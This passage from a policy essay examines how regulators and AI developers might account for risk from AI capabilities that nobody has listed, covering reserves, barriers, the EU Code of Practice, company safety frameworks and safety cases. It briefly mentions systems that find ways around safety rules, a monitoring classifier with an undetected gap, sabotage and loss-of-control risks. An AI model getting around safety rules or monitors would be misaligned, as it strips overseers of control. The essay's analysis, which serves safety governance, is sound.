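Instead of asking each developer for a catch-all probability, a regulator could keep the threshold of 0.03 for the total risk and allow the listed pathways to account for at most 0.02 of it. The system in the running example would pass by 0.0001.

The arithmetic is almost the same as adding a leak of 0.01, but nobody has to claim that the remainder is 0.01. The regulator chooses the reserve once, for every developer, and can defend it as a decision about how cautious to be. This also makes it harder for a developer to adjust the number for a particular release.

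Like a fixed leak, a single reserve does not change with a system's capabilities. Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers that are larger where measurements are less accurate and where the possible harm is more serious. A developer would need stronger evidence to reduce a buffer. If the buffer were 20 percent of the threshold, the limit on known risk would be 0.024 and the system would pass. If it were 50 percent, the limit would be 0.015 and the system would fail.

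Measurement error is a poor guide to the size of the remainder, though. A field with many precise tests would get a small buffer, yet an important capability in that field may have no test. Cybersecurity has dozens of benchmarks, but none of the published ones described earlier measured coordination among hundreds of agents. A regulator could allow for this by also considering how often capabilities in the field have come as a surprise.

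A reserve can also encourage the wrong safeguards. Caputo and colleagues describe a "risk budget", under which a company may choose any mix of safeguards that reduces its estimated risk to an acceptable level. If the reserve is fixed, the company gets no credit for reducing the remainder. In the example above, the narrow filter would reduce the known risk more than restricted access would, so the company would have a reason to choose it even though the total risk would be higher. Caputo and colleagues also describe an alternative, in which a regulator mandates certain safeguards regardless of cost. They think this may work better while the science is immature, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk.

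Anthropic has tried a reserve based on capability instead of probability. Its original safety policy included a "6x scaling buffer", meant to ensure that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous, even if its effective training compute grew sixfold. In October 2024 the company disclosed that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this buffer. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observations and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time.

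A reserve of 0.01 has a similar weakness, because nobody can check whether the true remainder fits inside it.

### Requiring barriers

A decision-maker who distrusts all these numbers can compare the known risk with the threshold and separately require protections against everything else. For example, the developer might have to release the system in stages, monitor how people use it and report serious incidents. These protections, like a reactor's containment building, may work against a cause that nobody listed.

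Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they reviewed combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. An airliner, for instance, must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Bank regulators test whether banks could survive specified crises. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs fixed requirements too, and that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero.

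They also explain why nobody can meet that standard with current AI systems. Engineers can prove that a reactor withstands a fixed list of accidents, but there is no complete list for a general-purpose AI system. The system may find ways around a safety rule, and some catastrophes, such as losing control of the system, are impossible to test directly. In aviation, too, the engine-failure rule doesn't reduce the probability of a crash to zero, because an aircraft can lose more than one engine. Barriers for AI can lower the remainder, but for now they cannot eliminate it.

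Every barrier rests on assumptions that may be wrong. Staged release assumes that problems will appear while few people have access. Suppose an unlisted capability leads to serious harm once in a million sessions. A first stage of 100,000 sessions has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 3 million sessions. Staging works much better if there are warning signs. If a harmless precursor occurs once in 10,000 sessions, the first stage will almost certainly contain several examples, although someone still has to recognise them as warnings.

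The first users must also resemble later ones. Vetted companies are less likely than criminals to attempt anything dangerous, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence that a public release would be safe. A developer can withdraw access only while the model runs on its own computers, not after people have downloaded it.

Monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter that looks for dangerous requests or answers. If a filter for a known danger could have an undetected gap for that long, a developer cannot assume that monitoring will catch unfamiliar dangers.

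Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong. But Caputo and colleagues think they may be necessary, because people keep finding ways to make released systems more capable, and no evaluator will predict all of them.

A rough catch-all probability can help a developer decide how strong a barrier has to be. The developer's stage-by-stage estimate of the remainder ranged from 0.0002 to 0.12, and the system passes if the remainder is below about 0.0103. At the top of the range, a barrier would therefore have to prevent about 91 percent of the harm from unlisted pathways. The developer can partly test whether a barrier does this by asking a red team to attack it using dangerous capabilities that its designers did not know about. This test is more practical than trying to settle whether the remainder is 0.0002 or 0.12, and the developer can use the results directly to improve the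 barrier.

### What governments ask for

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, and to consider other ways of tracking risks that have no metric yet. It also asks for procedures to deal with previously unknown risks once someone identifies them. These steps make gaps visible but do not quantify them. A developer that followed them could record the fourth pathway as unmeasured and still report a risk of 0.0199.

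The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The rules on severe risks are in a chapter that is available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Several of them concern the remainder:

- Signatories must include open-ended testing in their evaluations, in order to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".
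- They must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but may do so in words such as "moderate".
- They must apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.
- After release, they must monitor the system and, in most cases, give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

The Code requires an "appropriate" safety margin but sets no figure for it. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that understate what the system can do, safeguards that people get around, and uncertainties such as the historical accuracy of similar assessments. This last requirement gives a company a reason to use something like NASA's margin ratios.

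However, signatories apply the margin to risks that they have identified. They must also judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, but the Code has no separate allowance for risks they missed. It relies mainly on open-ended testing, monitoring and incident reports to find those. Signatories normally define the Code's risk tiers by capability and must make them measurable, so a capability without a test cannot trigger a tier. The study of benchmark questions showed that the six benchmarks it covered had no questions about some of the capabilities and tendencies named in the Code.

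Before release, each signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, describes the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, and gives details of the safety margins. A company could therefore have given the office a numerical margin that the public has not seen. METR's (2025) template for companies writing their own frameworks repeats the Code's call for open-ended testing and "appropriate safety margins".

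### What AI companies publish

None of the three companies appears to have published a probability for capabilities that it does not measure. Anthropic comes closest to assessing total risk. Its safety policy has required regular Risk Reports since February 2026. Anthropic says these reports will explain how capabilities, possible routes to harm and safeguards fit together, and will assess the overall level of risk.

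Anthropic describes these reports as quantifying risk, but it publishes its ratings in words. In a report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might itself take harmful actions, it called the overall risk "very low but not negligible", excluding harm in which people's own malicious actions play a central part. Nobody can add "very low" to a known risk of 0.0199 or compare it with a threshold of 0.03. Two readers may understand it differently, and a later incident could hardly prove either of them wrong.

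The company's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, runs to 186 pages (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). According to the blog post on the report, two of its four risk ratings had worsened, though none was above "low". The rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", but the company was less confident in it because AI systems had saturated its best tests. A numerical range would have shown how much the uncertainty had grown.

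Anthropic has also responded to weak evidence by applying stricter rules. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, as if each had reached the threshold. This policy needs no estimate of the remainder, but it works only for a capability that already has a name and a threshold.

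Outside reviewers can find some of what a company has missed. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February report and concluded that it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a negative one. In the terms used here, the first problem belongs in a leak and the second in a model-error term. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request such reviews and has had to approve the reviewers. Even so, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the reports still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

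In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to keep running a process to identify and analyse categories of catastrophic risk that nobody yet knew about. The second version, dated April 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), no longer includes this search as a separate element. OpenAI instead uses a broader risk assessment to decide which capabilities to track. To qualify for full tracking, a risk must be measurable, among other conditions. OpenAI may study a danger that it cannot yet measure, such as an AI system copying itself to other computers, but the danger has no threshold that would require specific safeguards.

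This is practical, because a company cannot enforce a threshold without a test. But it also means that protections are weakest against capabilities that have no test, however dangerous they are.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2025, also relies on capability thresholds. The company sets critical levels for particular kinds of capability and tests whether a system is approaching them, so an unlisted capability has no critical level. Touzet and colleagues write that the company also proposes deciding how robust its safeguards must be by using *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

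### Arguing from inability

A safety case consists of a main claim, the smaller claims it is divided into, and evidence for each smaller claim. It also includes a list of *defeaters*, which are conditions under which the argument would fail. In an *inability argument*, the main claim is that the system is safe because it isn't capable of causing the harm.

Touzet and colleagues describe a template by Goemans and others for making this argument about cyberattacks. The developer divides the claim into scenarios, each with a specific attacker, method and target. It usually cannot test directly whether a system would enable a real attack, so it tests a related claim instead, such as whether the system can solve a set of hacking tasks. If the system fails even when testers do their best to help it, the developer concludes that the system could not enable the attack.

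An unlisted capability can defeat the argument if the list of scenarios is incomplete or if the substitute tasks leave out a skill that the real attack needs. The developer can claim that the list covers every important scenario, but the model's failure on the hacking tasks is not evidence for that claim. Touzet and colleagues point out that people who write safety cases do not try to map every way in which a system could fail. They also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warns that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it is unsafe. She recommends trying to prove it unsafe instead.

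Being confident in a whole safety case is difficult because every part has to be true. If the case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95 percent confident in each, its confidence in all ten is only about 60 percent. To be 95 percent confident overall, it would need about 99.5 percent confidence in each. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method has part of this problem, but they believe that simulations based on ranges of values still allow confident overall conclusions. That may be true of the pathways they list, but the simulations leave out any pathway that nobody entered.

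The inability argument is strongest for weak systems. If a system fails even easy tasks in many different fields, it probably also lacks dangerous skills that nobody has listed. As systems improve and saturate the tests, developers lose this general evidence and have to rely more on their list of dangerous skills being complete. They can then argue that their safeguards would prevent harm even if the system had a dangerous capability, but this argument again depends on the assumptions behind barriers.

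A developer can convert doubt about whether its list of scenarios is complete into a catch-all probability. Suppose it is 80 percent confident that the list covers every dangerous capability the system has. The remaining 20 percent is the probability that an unlisted dangerous capability exists, which is the first stage of the catch-all. With the earlier values of 0.4 for misuse and 0.1 for harm, the catch-all is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.008. This brings the total to 0.0277, and the system passes, but it would fail if confidence in the list were below about 74 percent. With the most pessimistic values for misuse and harm, 0.8 and 0.3, the developer would need about 96 percent confidence for the system to pass.
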